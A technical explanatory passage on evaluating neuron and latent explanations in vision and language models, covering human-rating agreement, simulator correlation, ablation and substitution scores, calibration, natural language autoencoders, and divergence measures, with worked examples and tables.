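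Even the newer figures may be optimistic, because the raters agreed with each other less in the main study than in the trial. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.395 in the trial, but in the main study it was only 0.274 for explanations of one model's neurons and 0.191 for the other's. The trial neurons had unambiguous concepts, whereas some phrases in the main study are hard for anyone to apply, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which one method sometimes produced. When three of the authors labelled images for the trial neurons, their kappa was 0.774, so much of the disagreement in the trial came from the raters rather than the images.

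### Which explanations won

The two models were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. To choose which methods to include, the researchers first scored eight of them automatically, with SigLIP as the simulator. The five they chose work in quite different ways:

- Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts fitted to its whole range of activation. For this comparison, it could use only one concept.
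- CLIP-Dissect chooses from a fixed list of words.
- INVERT chooses the ImageNet class, or group of classes, that best separates high activations from low ones.
- Describe-and-Dissect has a language model write a description from the top-activating images.
- MAIA is a language-model agent that can inspect top-activating images and also generate or edit images to test its ideas.

The table gives each method's average correlation using labels from SigLIP alone, from people with the SigLIP prior, and from people with the fixed prior.

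| Method | ResNet: SigLIP | ResNet: people + SigLIP | ResNet: people | ViT: SigLIP | ViT: people + SigLIP | ViT: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
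| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. With the SigLIP prior, the simulator and the human raters ranked all five methods in the same order on ViT, and on ResNet only CLIP-Dissect and INVERT swapped places. Some of this agreement arises because both rankings use SigLIP. With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect still took the top two places on both models, but on ViT, Describe-and-Dissect rose from last to third and MAIA fell from third to last. The automated score identified the best method, but the human ratings are too noisy to confirm the rest of its ranking, since the gaps between the bottom three methods are about the size of the standard errors.

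Linear Explanations' lead also depends on the prior. With the SigLIP prior, it beat all four competitors by a statistically significant margin on both models. With the fixed prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant on either model. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so any systematic mistake SigLIP makes about an image could influence both the choice of concept and its score in the method's favour. Oikarinen and Weng also developed the top two methods, but the raters could not have knowingly favoured those methods because they saw only a phrase and some images.

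A separate check gives the result some support. For each class in three other image sets, the researchers found the ResNet neuron whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name and tested how well that neuron detected the class. Neurons found through Linear Explanations did best on all three sets, though on one the lead over CLIP-Dissect was only 0.727 to 0.726.

*Beyond Top Activations* attributes Linear Explanations' better results to fitting the whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA concentrate on the strongest activations, and their descriptions tend to be too specific to cover the weaker ones. Both methods are also less consistent. For one ResNet neuron, MAIA produced "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", a better description than any competitor's, but for others it missed the concept. MAIA also needed roughly 255 hours of computing for the full ResNet layer,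 compared with about one hour for Linear Explanations.

The scores are low. Most of the human scores are below 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to only 4% of the variance in the activations. Rater error and the limit of one concept per explanation both lower the scores. When Linear Explanations could use several concepts (an average of 4.7 per neuron on ResNet), its automated score on ResNet rose from 0.241 to 0.377. Many neurons are also polysemantic, such as a ResNet neuron that fires on both trains and invertebrates. But a few ViT neurons had explanations scoring above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on ibex and mountain goats.

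### What carries over to text

The case against the top-activation test also applies to language models. Recall leaves out the same inputs whether they are photographs or passages, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that it failed their test on language models too. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA probably did poorly because they work from top-activating inputs, and the same problem applies to OpenAI's explainer, which works from top-activating excerpts. Oikarinen and colleagues think that language-model explainers might do better on SAE latents, because a latent is more likely to respond to one thing, which makes its top-activating inputs more representative.

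Rating text would cost more than rating images. A rater can check 15 small images in about 15 seconds, but 15 excerpts of 64 tokens contain roughly 700 words and take about three minutes to read. At the same hourly pay, the price per pair would rise from $2.16 to about $26. Giving each excerpt a single label would also lose the token-by-token detail that OpenAI's simulator provides. A language model could take SigLIP's role in choosing excerpts, but the savings would again depend on how well it recognises the concept.

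Existing tests on text cover parts of this design. EleutherAI's detection test mixes excerpts from all levels of a latent's activation with random non-activating ones, but a language model judges them. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on a method for explaining SAE latents, used three human annotators. They read an explanation and two texts, one that strongly activated the latent and one with a similar meaning that did not activate it at all, and picked the one they thought was activating. They were right on an average of 43.67 out of 50 latents with *SAEExplainer*'s explanations and 31.67 with those from a competing method, Activation Oracles. Guessing would give 25. An explanation as broad as "an animal" would do badly on this test because it would often fit both texts. But the annotators never saw a text that activated the latent weakly, so an explanation that covers only the latent's strongest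 responses could still get a perfect score.

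## Replacing a neuron with its simulated activations

An explanation can score well in simulation and with a human rater and still miss something the subject model depends on. Bills and colleagues tested for this by replacing a neuron's activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the explanation covers everything about the neuron that the model uses, and the simulator applies it well, the predictions should barely change.

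### One neuron, three runs

The subject model first reads an excerpt normally. At every token it outputs a probability for each next token, and these distributions are the reference for the rest of the test. The simulator has already predicted the neuron's activation on each token of the same excerpt.

The model then processes the excerpt again, while a program replaces the neuron's activation at every token with the simulated value. The other 6,399 neurons in the block keep their real activations because none of them takes input from this one. Later blocks use the altered value, and their attention layers carry information forward, so an error at one token can also change the predictions at later tokens.

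In a third run, the program replaces the neuron's activation on every token with its average activation, a method called mean ablation. This keeps the neuron's typical level but removes any information that changes in its activation could have given the model.

The researchers compare each altered run with the reference using Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. They average it over tokens and excerpts, once for the simulated values and once for mean ablation. Atkinson and Feucht write the ablation score as

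$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ denotes the model's output distributions on excerpt $x$. Setting $n=s(x)$ replaces neuron $n$'s activations with the simulated ones, and setting $n=\mu$ replaces them with the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the divergence averaged over token positions, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over excerpts.

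Suppose the simulated values cause an average divergence of 0.002 and mean ablation causes 0.005. The score is 1 − 0.002/0.005, or 0.6, so the simulation avoids 60% of the change that mean ablation causes. A score of 1 means the model's output is the same as with the real neuron, and a score of 0 means the simulated values change the output as much as mean ablation does. If the simulated values caused a divergence of 0.010, the score would be −1, and larger divergences would give lower scores.

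Because the score is a ratio, it does not depend on how important the neuron is. If both divergences were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.6. A neuron whose output weights are all zero can have a high correlation score, but its ablation score is undefined because both divergences are zero.

### Putting the predictions on the neuron's scale

The simulator predicts values from 0 to 10, but the neuron's real activations might peak at 3 or at 40. The mismatch doesn't affect the correlation, but it would distort the substitution, so the researchers first calibrate the predictions with a straight line, $s'_i = c\,s_i + d$. Oikarinen and Weng give OpenAI's choice of slope and intercept as

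$$c = r\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s}, \qquad d = \bar a - c\,\bar s$$

where $r$ is the correlation score and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated activations. The calibrated values have the same mean as the real ones but only $r$ times their spread. Shrinking the spread is the sensible way to treat an imperfect forecast, since a bold prediction that turns out wrong costs more than a cautious one. This line gives the smallest total squared error of any straight line. If the correlation is zero, the line is flat, the substitution is the same as mean ablation, and the ablation score is 0.

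The sentence "The shop opens on Tuesday morning", from the earlier worked example, shows how much calibration matters. The simulated activations had a correlation of 0.89 with the real ones, and halving every simulated value and then adding 3 did not change that correlation.

| Values put into the network | The | shop | opens | on | Tuesday | morning | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
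| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average activation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Simulated, uncalibrated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Simulated, halved plus 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 7 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| Either simulation, calibrated | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.44 | −0.12 | 4.36 | 1.56 | 4.32 |

Without calibration, a simulation that correlates at 0.89 is no closer to the real activations than a constant, and the distorted version's error is almost three times as large. Calibration gives both versions the same values and cuts their error to about a fifth of the constant's. Bills and colleagues fitted the calibration line on the same excerpts they used for scoring. This helps the simulation slightly, because the real activations determine the line's slope and intercept, but adjusting two numbers does little to fit hundreds of tokens.

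### The ablation score to expect from a given correlation

A simple assumption links the two scores. Suppose that the change in output at each token is proportional to the squared error in the activation, with the same factor $k$ on every token. Squared error is a reasonable starting point for small errors. The divergence is zero when there is no error and rises on either side, so close to that point it curves like a parabola. The factor then cancels:

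$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{k\sum_i (a_i - s'_i)^2}{k\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2} = 1 - (1 - r^2) = r^2$$

The middle step holds because the best-fitting line explains a fraction $r^2$ of the variance. In the example, 1 − 4.32/20 is 0.784, which is the square of the unrounded correlation. A correlation of 0.9 should give an ablation score of 0.81, and a correlation of 0.5 should give 0.25. At 0.15, roughly the average for GPT-2 XL's neurons, the expected score is 0.02.

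If this assumption held exactly, the substitution test would be redundant, because squaring the correlation would give the same result. The test is informative to the extent that its results differ from $r^2$.

### The shortfall in OpenAI's results

Bills and colleagues found that explanations with higher correlations had higher ablation scores on average. But explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only about 0.6 on top-and-random excerpts and 0.3 on random-only excerpts. Under the benchmark, these simulations should have caused 19% as much change as mean ablation. They caused 40% as much on the top-and-random excerpts and 70% as much on the random-only ones. Someone who knew only the ablation scores and assumed the benchmark would infer correlations of about 0.77 and 0.55.

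One explanation for the gap is that the model's output is more sensitive to the neuron on some tokens than on others. If $k_i$ is the sensitivity at token $i$, the score becomes

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i k_i\,(a_i - s'_i)^2}{\sum_i k_i\,(a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

and it falls below $r^2$ when the simulator's errors are concentrated on the more sensitive tokens. In the example, the simulator missed the neuron's weak response to "on". Suppose the model uses that response to predict that a weekday comes next, and its output is ten times as sensitive there as at the other tokens. The weighted error rises from 4.32 to 15.6. The error from mean ablation stays at 20, because the neuron's activation on "on" happens to equal its average. The ablation score falls from 0.78 to 0.22 while the correlation stays at 0.89.

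To produce OpenAI's averages in this way on top-and-random excerpts, the output would have to be about 2.1 times as sensitive where the simulation is wrong as where the neuron departs from its average. On random-only excerpts, it would have to be about 3.7 times as sensitive. That would mean the explanations tend to miss the activations that most affect the model's output.

The shortfall could also come from the way large changes affect the output. Once a neuron's signal has dropped far enough to change the prediction, a further drop may make little difference. Mean ablation, which flattens the neuron's highest peaks, would then cause less change than the squared error suggests, and the simulator's many small errors would look worse by comparison. If the output change grew in proportion to the error instead of its square, and the errors had a distribution of the same shape as the activations,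 the expected score would be

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

which is 0.56 at a correlation of 0.9. This is close to OpenAI's top-and-random result but well above the random-only one. A neuron that is silent on most tokens and has a few high peaks also breaks the assumption about shapes. Its simulator will typically make small errors on many tokens, which lowers the expected score further.

Uneven sensitivity suggests that the explanation leaves out something important, while a levelling-off of large changes could lower the score of even a good explanation if the simulator is imperfect. Researchers can't tell these two causes apart from average scores alone. They would need the errors and output changes for each token, or a comparison in which the same simulator is given a better explanation of the same neuron.

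Atkinson and Feucht call the substitution test the "gold standard", but Bills and colleagues used correlation for the rest of their work because it is much simpler to compute. Both scores need the same simulator calls. For correlation, a single run of GPT-2 XL over a text records the real activations of all 307,200 neurons. The substitution test needs two altered runs per excerpt, separately for each neuron, or about six million extra runs with ten excerpts per neuron.

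Using correlation to compare explanation methods is easy to defend, because a method with higher correlations should also have higher ablation scores on average. It is harder to justify treating a single correlation as the share of a neuron's function that the explanation accounts for. A user who sees a correlation of 0.9 and concludes that the neuron is nearly understood would be wrong about most of its effect on random text.

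### The same test in image models

Oikarinen and Weng extended the substitution test to image classifiers when they introduced Linear Explanations. The test took less compute with image models because their simulator, a version of SigLIP, processes each image only once, however many phrases it judges. This let them score every neuron in the last group of layers in ResNet-50 on 10,000 images, whereas OpenAI used a handful of excerpts. They fitted the explanations on 35,000 other images and used another 5,000 for calibration. Since they scored the neurons on an unselected sample of images, the test corresponds to OpenAI's harder random-only setting.

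They also measured the output change with the classifier's cross-entropy loss instead of JSD. This loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. They summed the absolute changes in this loss over all images and divided by the same sum for mean ablation.

Using the change in loss instead of a divergence changes the benchmark. Disturbing the neuron can only raise a divergence, but it can raise or lower the loss, so the slope of the loss need not be zero at zero error. For small errors, the absolute change in loss is therefore roughly proportional to the error, and the benchmark becomes $1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$, again assuming that errors and activations have similarly shaped distributions. At low correlations, this is about $r^2/2$.

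The comparison included CLIP-Dissect, two versions of Linear Explanations, and two older methods, Network Dissection and MILAN. Network Dissection matches a neuron's high activations to concepts that people have marked in images, and MILAN uses a trained network to describe the 15 images that activate the neuron most. The table lists each method's average correlation, the score the formula predicts, and the scores Oikarinen and Weng measured under two kinds of calibration.

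| Method | Correlation | Predicted ablation score | Measured, OpenAI's calibration | Measured, optimised calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Linear Explanations, from image labels | 0.292 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| Linear Explanations, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.073 |

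The scores are low, but roughly what one should expect from correlations this low. Even the best explanations avoid only 7% of the change that mean ablation causes, and Oikarinen and Weng describe the older methods as performing very poorly. The weaker methods score a little higher than predicted, probably because neurons vary. The expected score rises faster than the correlation, so a few well-explained neurons raise the average by more than the poorly explained ones lower it. Linear Explanations scores somewhat below the prediction with OpenAI's calibration and matches it with the optimised one.

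Oikarinen and Weng also plotted the two scores against each other and found a clear quadratic relationship across all the methods. This supports OpenAI's use of correlation as a stand-in, at least for ranking. But few explanations in the image study came close to a correlation of 0.9, where OpenAI found its large gap, so the result doesn't settle what happens there.

OpenAI's straight line minimises the squared error in the activations, but the score depends on the output. Oikarinen and Weng instead adjusted the slope and intercept by gradient descent to maximise the ablation score, then scored the result on separate images. The scores rose by 15% to 49%, and the ranking of the methods did not change. Some of the shortfall in GPT-2 XL may therefore come from the calibration rather than the explanations, but even a 49% rise would lift OpenAI's random-only score only from 0.3 to about 0.45.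 Optimising took a hundred passes through the calibration images, so Oikarinen and Weng recommend the simpler formula for neurons in earlier layers.

### Where a neuron's effect comes from

Oikarinen and Weng had another reason to distrust explanations based on a neuron's highest activations. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the loss and accuracy changed on each of the 50,000 validation images. For each image, they combined the two changes into one number and took its absolute value. They then calculated what share of the total came from the images that activated the neuron most.

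| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 100 matters about 7.6 times as much as a typical one, but these images are too few to account for much of what the neuron does. MILAN describes a neuron from its top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect from its top 100, so over 98% of the neuron's effect comes from images that neither method examines. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, with the top 100 images accounting for 2% of it in the last group of layers and 0.3% in the first layer.

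Effects outside the peaks matter because a neuron can respond to different things at different activation levels. One ResNet neuron fires most on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but its lower activations are mostly for dogs and similar animals. Linear Explanations included both the snow and the animals, while the other methods reported only the snow.

These percentages probably overstate how much weaker activations matter in language models. A neuron in GPT-2 XL is close to zero on most tokens, so replacing it with zero there changes almost nothing, and its peaks should account for a larger share of its effect. Ignoring the signs also makes the effect look more spread out than it may be in practice, because small gains and losses on thousands of images add up even if they cancel out in the model's overall accuracy. But the result fits OpenAI's data in one respect, since the ablation score at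 a given correlation is lower on random text, where the weaker activations make up more of what the explanation has to predict.

### Replacing a whole layer

Replacing one neuron at a time leaves the rest of the network to compute as usual, so small errors don't accumulate. Paulo and Belrose (2025) went further in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They tried replacing part of a working language model with English explanations to see whether it still worked.

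The researchers chose the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, and trained a transcoder to replace it. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. This one had 32,768 latents, of which 32 could be active on any token. An automated pipeline generated an explanation for each latent. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B each explanation with a passage of text, and it predicted, from 0 to 10, how strongly the latent would respond to the last token. They put these predictions into the transcoder in place of the latents' real activations and measured Pythia's next-token loss. Doing this for 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions.

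Simulating every latent raised the loss about as much as replacing the MLP's output with zeros. An ablation score that used zero instead of the mean as its baseline would therefore be close to 0. The loss matched that of a Pythia checkpoint 10–15% of the way through training. Some of this increase came from the transcoder, which on its own raised the loss to that of a checkpoint about 25% of the way through training. An SAE trained on the same layer gave similar results.

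Paulo and Belrose mostly blame explanations that are not specific enough. When a latent was inactive, the simulator correctly predicted this about 80% of the time on average. On a balanced test with 100 activating passages and 100 others, that would mean 20 false alarms. In the transcoder, however, about 32,700 latents are inactive on every token, so an error rate of 20% switches on some 6,500 latents that should be off, alongside at most 32 that should be on. Even at 99% accuracy, there would be over 300 false alarms, ten times the number of active latents. Keeping the false alarms below the number of active latents would require an accuracy above 99.9%.

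A straight-line calibration can't fix this, because it moves all of a latent's predictions together and leaves the false alarms in place. Paulo and Belrose used quantile normalisation, which keeps the predictions in the same order but gives them the distribution of the real activations. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, only the highest thousandth of its predictions stay above zero. Without this step, the rewritten model performed as if it had barely been trained. Quantile normalisation removed most of the false alarms, but also many correct predictions that didn't rank high enough.

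The small calibration sample limited how well this worked. The researchers could afford predictions on only 10,000 passages, one token from each. A typical latent is active on about ten of those, which makes the top of its distribution hard to estimate. When they normalised to the empirical distribution instead, the rewritten model did better than one with zeros in place of the MLP's output. They expect a sample of 100,000 would have had much the same effect, but they couldn't afford to check.

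Automated scores did identify the better explanations. Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the latents, choosing them either at random or by their scores on EleutherAI's detection test. Replacing random latents did more damage than zeroing them, while replacing the best-scoring ones did only slightly less damage than zeroing them. Explanations with higher detection scores also had fewer false alarms and missed activations.

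It is still uncertain how much of the failure is due to the explanations. Llama 3 8B is a small simulator by current standards, and a stronger one would probably produce fewer false positives from the same explanations. Paulo and Belrose did not try one. Their remedy was to improve the explanations, for instance by showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents so that it has to describe how they differ.

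### Activations rebuilt from text

A more recent method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses a passage of ordinary English to describe a model's activations at one token as a whole, rather than unit by unit. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activations into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activations. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared error between the rebuilt activations and the originals.

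*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models recover about 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations. This fraction is the counterpart of $r^2$ for a single neuron, so it corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.77 to 0.89. That is far above the average for GPT-2 XL's neurons, although an NLA can use a whole passage to describe only one moment in one text. The paper points out that a rebuilt activation can be accurate even if the text it came from is partly false, because the figure compares vectors, not claims.

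The recovered variance also doesn't measure the effect on the model's output. If all errors of the same size affected the output equally, putting the rebuilt activations into the model would avoid 60% to 80% of the change caused by replacing the originals with their average. OpenAI's results are a reason to expect less. An activation vector has thousands of components, and the model may depend heavily on some directions that contribute little to the total variance. Training an NLA on squared error does not specifically reward preserving those directions. The substitution test OpenAI used for neurons would show how much their loss affects the output.

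Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a related gap between how well NLAs reconstruct activations and how useful their descriptions are to someone investigating the model. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open model, and tested them throughout training. In one test, the model had to answer mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and a judge looked for a plausible method in the NLA's description of its activations. In another, the descriptions had to help identify the period in which a book was written. Performance on both tests improved early in training and then declined, while the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that NLAs may drop information useful to an investigator in favor of details that improve reconstruction more. In the extreme case, an NLA could reconstruct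 activations well by repeating the input text word for word, without describing what the model was doing with it.

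## What the divergence measure can and cannot detect

GPT-2 XL assigns probabilities to about 50,000 possible next tokens at every position in the text, and the ablation score reduces the changes in all these probabilities to one number. How informative that number is depends on how JSD responds to different kinds of change and on how the rest of the network responds when one neuron takes the wrong value.

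### KL divergence and JSD

Suppose the text so far is "The shop opens on" and only three tokens can come next. $P$ is the model's distribution in a normal run, $Q$ is its distribution when a program replaces one neuron's activations, and $M$ is the average of the two.

| Next token | $P$ | $Q$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Monday | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

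The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each token and weights it by $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

For the table, this is 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives a different value, 0.0920. It has no upper limit, because a token likely under $P$ and nearly impossible under $Q$ adds a very large term.

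JSD is the average of the KL divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from their midpoint:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The two divergences are 0.0227 and 0.0211, so the JSD is 0.0219, and exchanging $P$ and $Q$ makes no difference.

JSD cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. $M_i$ is at least half of $P_i$, so the ratio $P_i/M_i$ is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most ln 2. The divergence of $P$ from $M$ is a weighted average of these logarithms, so it is also at most ln 2, as is the divergence of $Q$ from $M$. JSD reaches this limit only when no token has a nonzero probability under both distributions.

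For small changes, JSD is about a quarter of the KL divergence. If $d_i = Q_i - P_i$ is small compared with $P_i$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac12\sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{P_i}$$

$M$ is halfway between $P$ and $Q$, so each difference between $M$ and either one is half the difference between $P$ and $Q$, and its square is a quarter as large. In the example, the JSD is 26% of the KL divergence.

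This factor of about four applies to both parts of the ablation score and cancels, so the two measures give nearly the same score for small changes. For large changes, the scores can differ widely. Suppose the model assigns 99% probability to "Tuesday". The simulated activations reduce this to 1%, mean ablation reduces it to 0.01%, and one other token has the remaining probability in each case. The KL divergences are 4.50 and 9.06, so the score is 0.50. The JSDs are 0.637 and 0.665, both close to the limit, so the score is 0.04. Replacing a single neuron should rarely change the output this much, but the limit matters more when researchers replace many units at once.

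### Change in loss and in logit difference

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the token that comes next in the text. If that token is "Tuesday", the loss rises from −ln 0.70 to −ln 0.50, an increase of 0.34. If it is "Monday", the loss falls by 0.41, because the altered model gives "Monday" a higher probability. If the three tokens followed in the proportions given by $P$, the average change would be 0.0851, which is the KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore the expected rise in loss on text that follows the model's own predictions. It counts a change as an error even if the change improves the model, which is right for testing whether a simulation reproduces the neuron.

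A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For "Tuesday" over "Monday", the difference drops from 1.25 to 0.51. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses this measure on a standard task called indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". On average, the model's logit for the right name is about 3.5 higher than for the wrong one, which means odds of about 33 to 1.

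Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Parts of the network add to the logits fairly directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, if a wrong answer was in the lead, damage that pushes all the probabilities closer together can lower that answer and look like an improvement in the logit difference. The researcher must also choose the two tokens in advance, which nobody could do for 307,200 neurons with unknown functions. That is a good reason for Bills and colleagues to have compared whole distributions.

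The choice of measure can change what researchers find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They altered one name in sentences like the one about Ann and Tom, then restored each head separately to its output on the original sentence. Two heads in GPT-2 small are known to make the right name less likely. Both stood out when the effect was measured by KL divergence or logit difference, but only one did when it was measured by the probability of the right name. That probability was already only 0.03 in the altered run, so restoring either head could lower it by 0.03 at most, and the second head's effect did not stand out from the rest.

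### Averages over many tokens

An average over every token can hide a failure on the few where a neuron has a large effect. In a scoring set of 640 tokens, for example, mean ablation might cause a divergence of 0.3 on one token, where the neuron determines the next word, and 0.001 on each of the others. The simulation fails completely on that one token, also causing a divergence of 0.3, but causes only 0.0001 on each of the others. The total divergence is 0.364 for the simulation and 0.939 for mean ablation, so the ablation score is 0.61 despite that failure.

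Effects this concentrated seem to be common. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that attention heads substantially affect the correct token's logit in only a small share of cases, so much of its analysis uses the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most. A separate ablation score for the tokens most changed by mean ablation would reveal the failure in the example, because the one important token scores 0.

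JSD also does not show which predictions changed. Suppose the normal probabilities are 0.50 for "Tuesday" and 0.25 each for "Monday" and "the". One simulation raises "Monday" to 0.35 and lowers "the" to 0.15, and another swaps those two values. If the neuron's role is to favour weekdays over other words, the first simulation exaggerates its effect and the second weakens it, but both give a JSD of 0.0105. The logit difference between "Monday" and "the" distinguishes them, since it is +0.85 in the first simulation and −0.85 in the second.

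Ignoring the direction of a change also has a benefit. Some components make a model's predictions worse, and leaving them out can make an incomplete account of the model look as good as a complete one. Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence avoids this by counting every deviation, but that it also counts variation the researcher may not care about.

### Ratios and samples

The ratio in the ablation score becomes unstable when a neuron has little effect on the model's output. Suppose the simulation is perfect, mean ablation causes a divergence of 0.0000002, and rounding error adds 0.0000001 to both measurements. The score is then 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, instead of 1. For a neuron with a mean-ablation effect of 0.002, the same rounding error would leave the score above 0.9999.

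Because the score has no lower limit, a few such neurons can also distort an average. If 20 neurons score 0.9 and one scores −17, the average is 0.05. Rushing and Nanda had this problem when they divided a similar ratio by a head's effect on individual tokens. They got extreme values that they could not interpret, and for one estimate they limited each fraction to between 0 and 100%. Atkinson and Feucht's formula partly avoids this by averaging over all the text before dividing, but each neuron still has its own denominator. Reporting a median, or leaving out neurons below a minimum effect, would make summaries more reliable.

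The ratio also depends on the mix of text, even with the same explanation and simulator. Suppose that on excerpts that mention weekdays, mean ablation causes a divergence of 0.010 and the simulation causes 0.002. On other excerpts, where the neuron activates only weakly, the figures are 0.001 and 0.0012. If half the excerpts mention weekdays, the score is 1 − 0.0032/0.011, or 0.71. If only one in a hundred does, the score is −0.11. Adding excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly therefore raises the score of a simulation that is good for strong activations and bad for weak ones. Both scores are correct, but each applies only to the mix of text it was measured on. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about any experiment that replaces activations.

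### Other values to put in the neuron's place

Mean ablation is one of several ways to remove a component's information:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from an unrelated input.
- Peak ablation uses the value that the component produces most often.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the model's output least on average.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so any extra damage from using the mean or zero must come from spoofing. Li and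 Janson start from the mean and use gradient descent to find a better constant.

They compared the methods on attention heads and whole MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Differences this large could change how good a simulation looks. The table shows this for a hypothetical component that matches all three medians. It assumes the simulation causes 40% as much change as mean ablation, which was OpenAI's average on top-and-random excerpts at a correlation of 0.9.

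| Baseline | Change from baseline (mean ablation = 1) | Change from simulation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.97 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Resampled | 1.86 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.21 |

The same simulation looks good when compared with zero but does worse than the optimal constant. For single neurons, the differences are probably much smaller. A neuron that is near zero on 9,999 of 10,000 tokens has a mean, peak and optimal constant all close to zero. The last row is also unfair to the simulation, because gradient descent fitted the constant to the output but did not adjust the simulated values. Oikarinen and Weng's optimised calibration would correct this. A line with zero slope can reproduce any constant, so with full optimisation the score could not fall below zero on the calibration data.

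Resampling raises scores even for a neuron with a single output. Under the squared-error benchmark from the previous section, mean ablation causes an error equal to the variance of the activations. Two independently drawn activations differ by twice the variance on average, so the expected score against resampling is

$$1 - \frac{1-r^2}{2} = \frac{1+r^2}{2}$$

A calibrated simulation with no correlation at all would score 0.5.

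The best baseline also varies between models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced randomly chosen units inside attention layers and measured the loss. With half of these units replaced in Mistral 7B, a language model, the loss rose from 1.89 to 2.35 with peak values, 2.43 with means and 2.49 with zeros. Resampled values raised it to between 4.52 and 5.88, but they came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so part of that increase reflects the strange inputs. In a vision transformer, peak values, means and zeros did not differ significantly. In RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss when 90% of the units were replaced.

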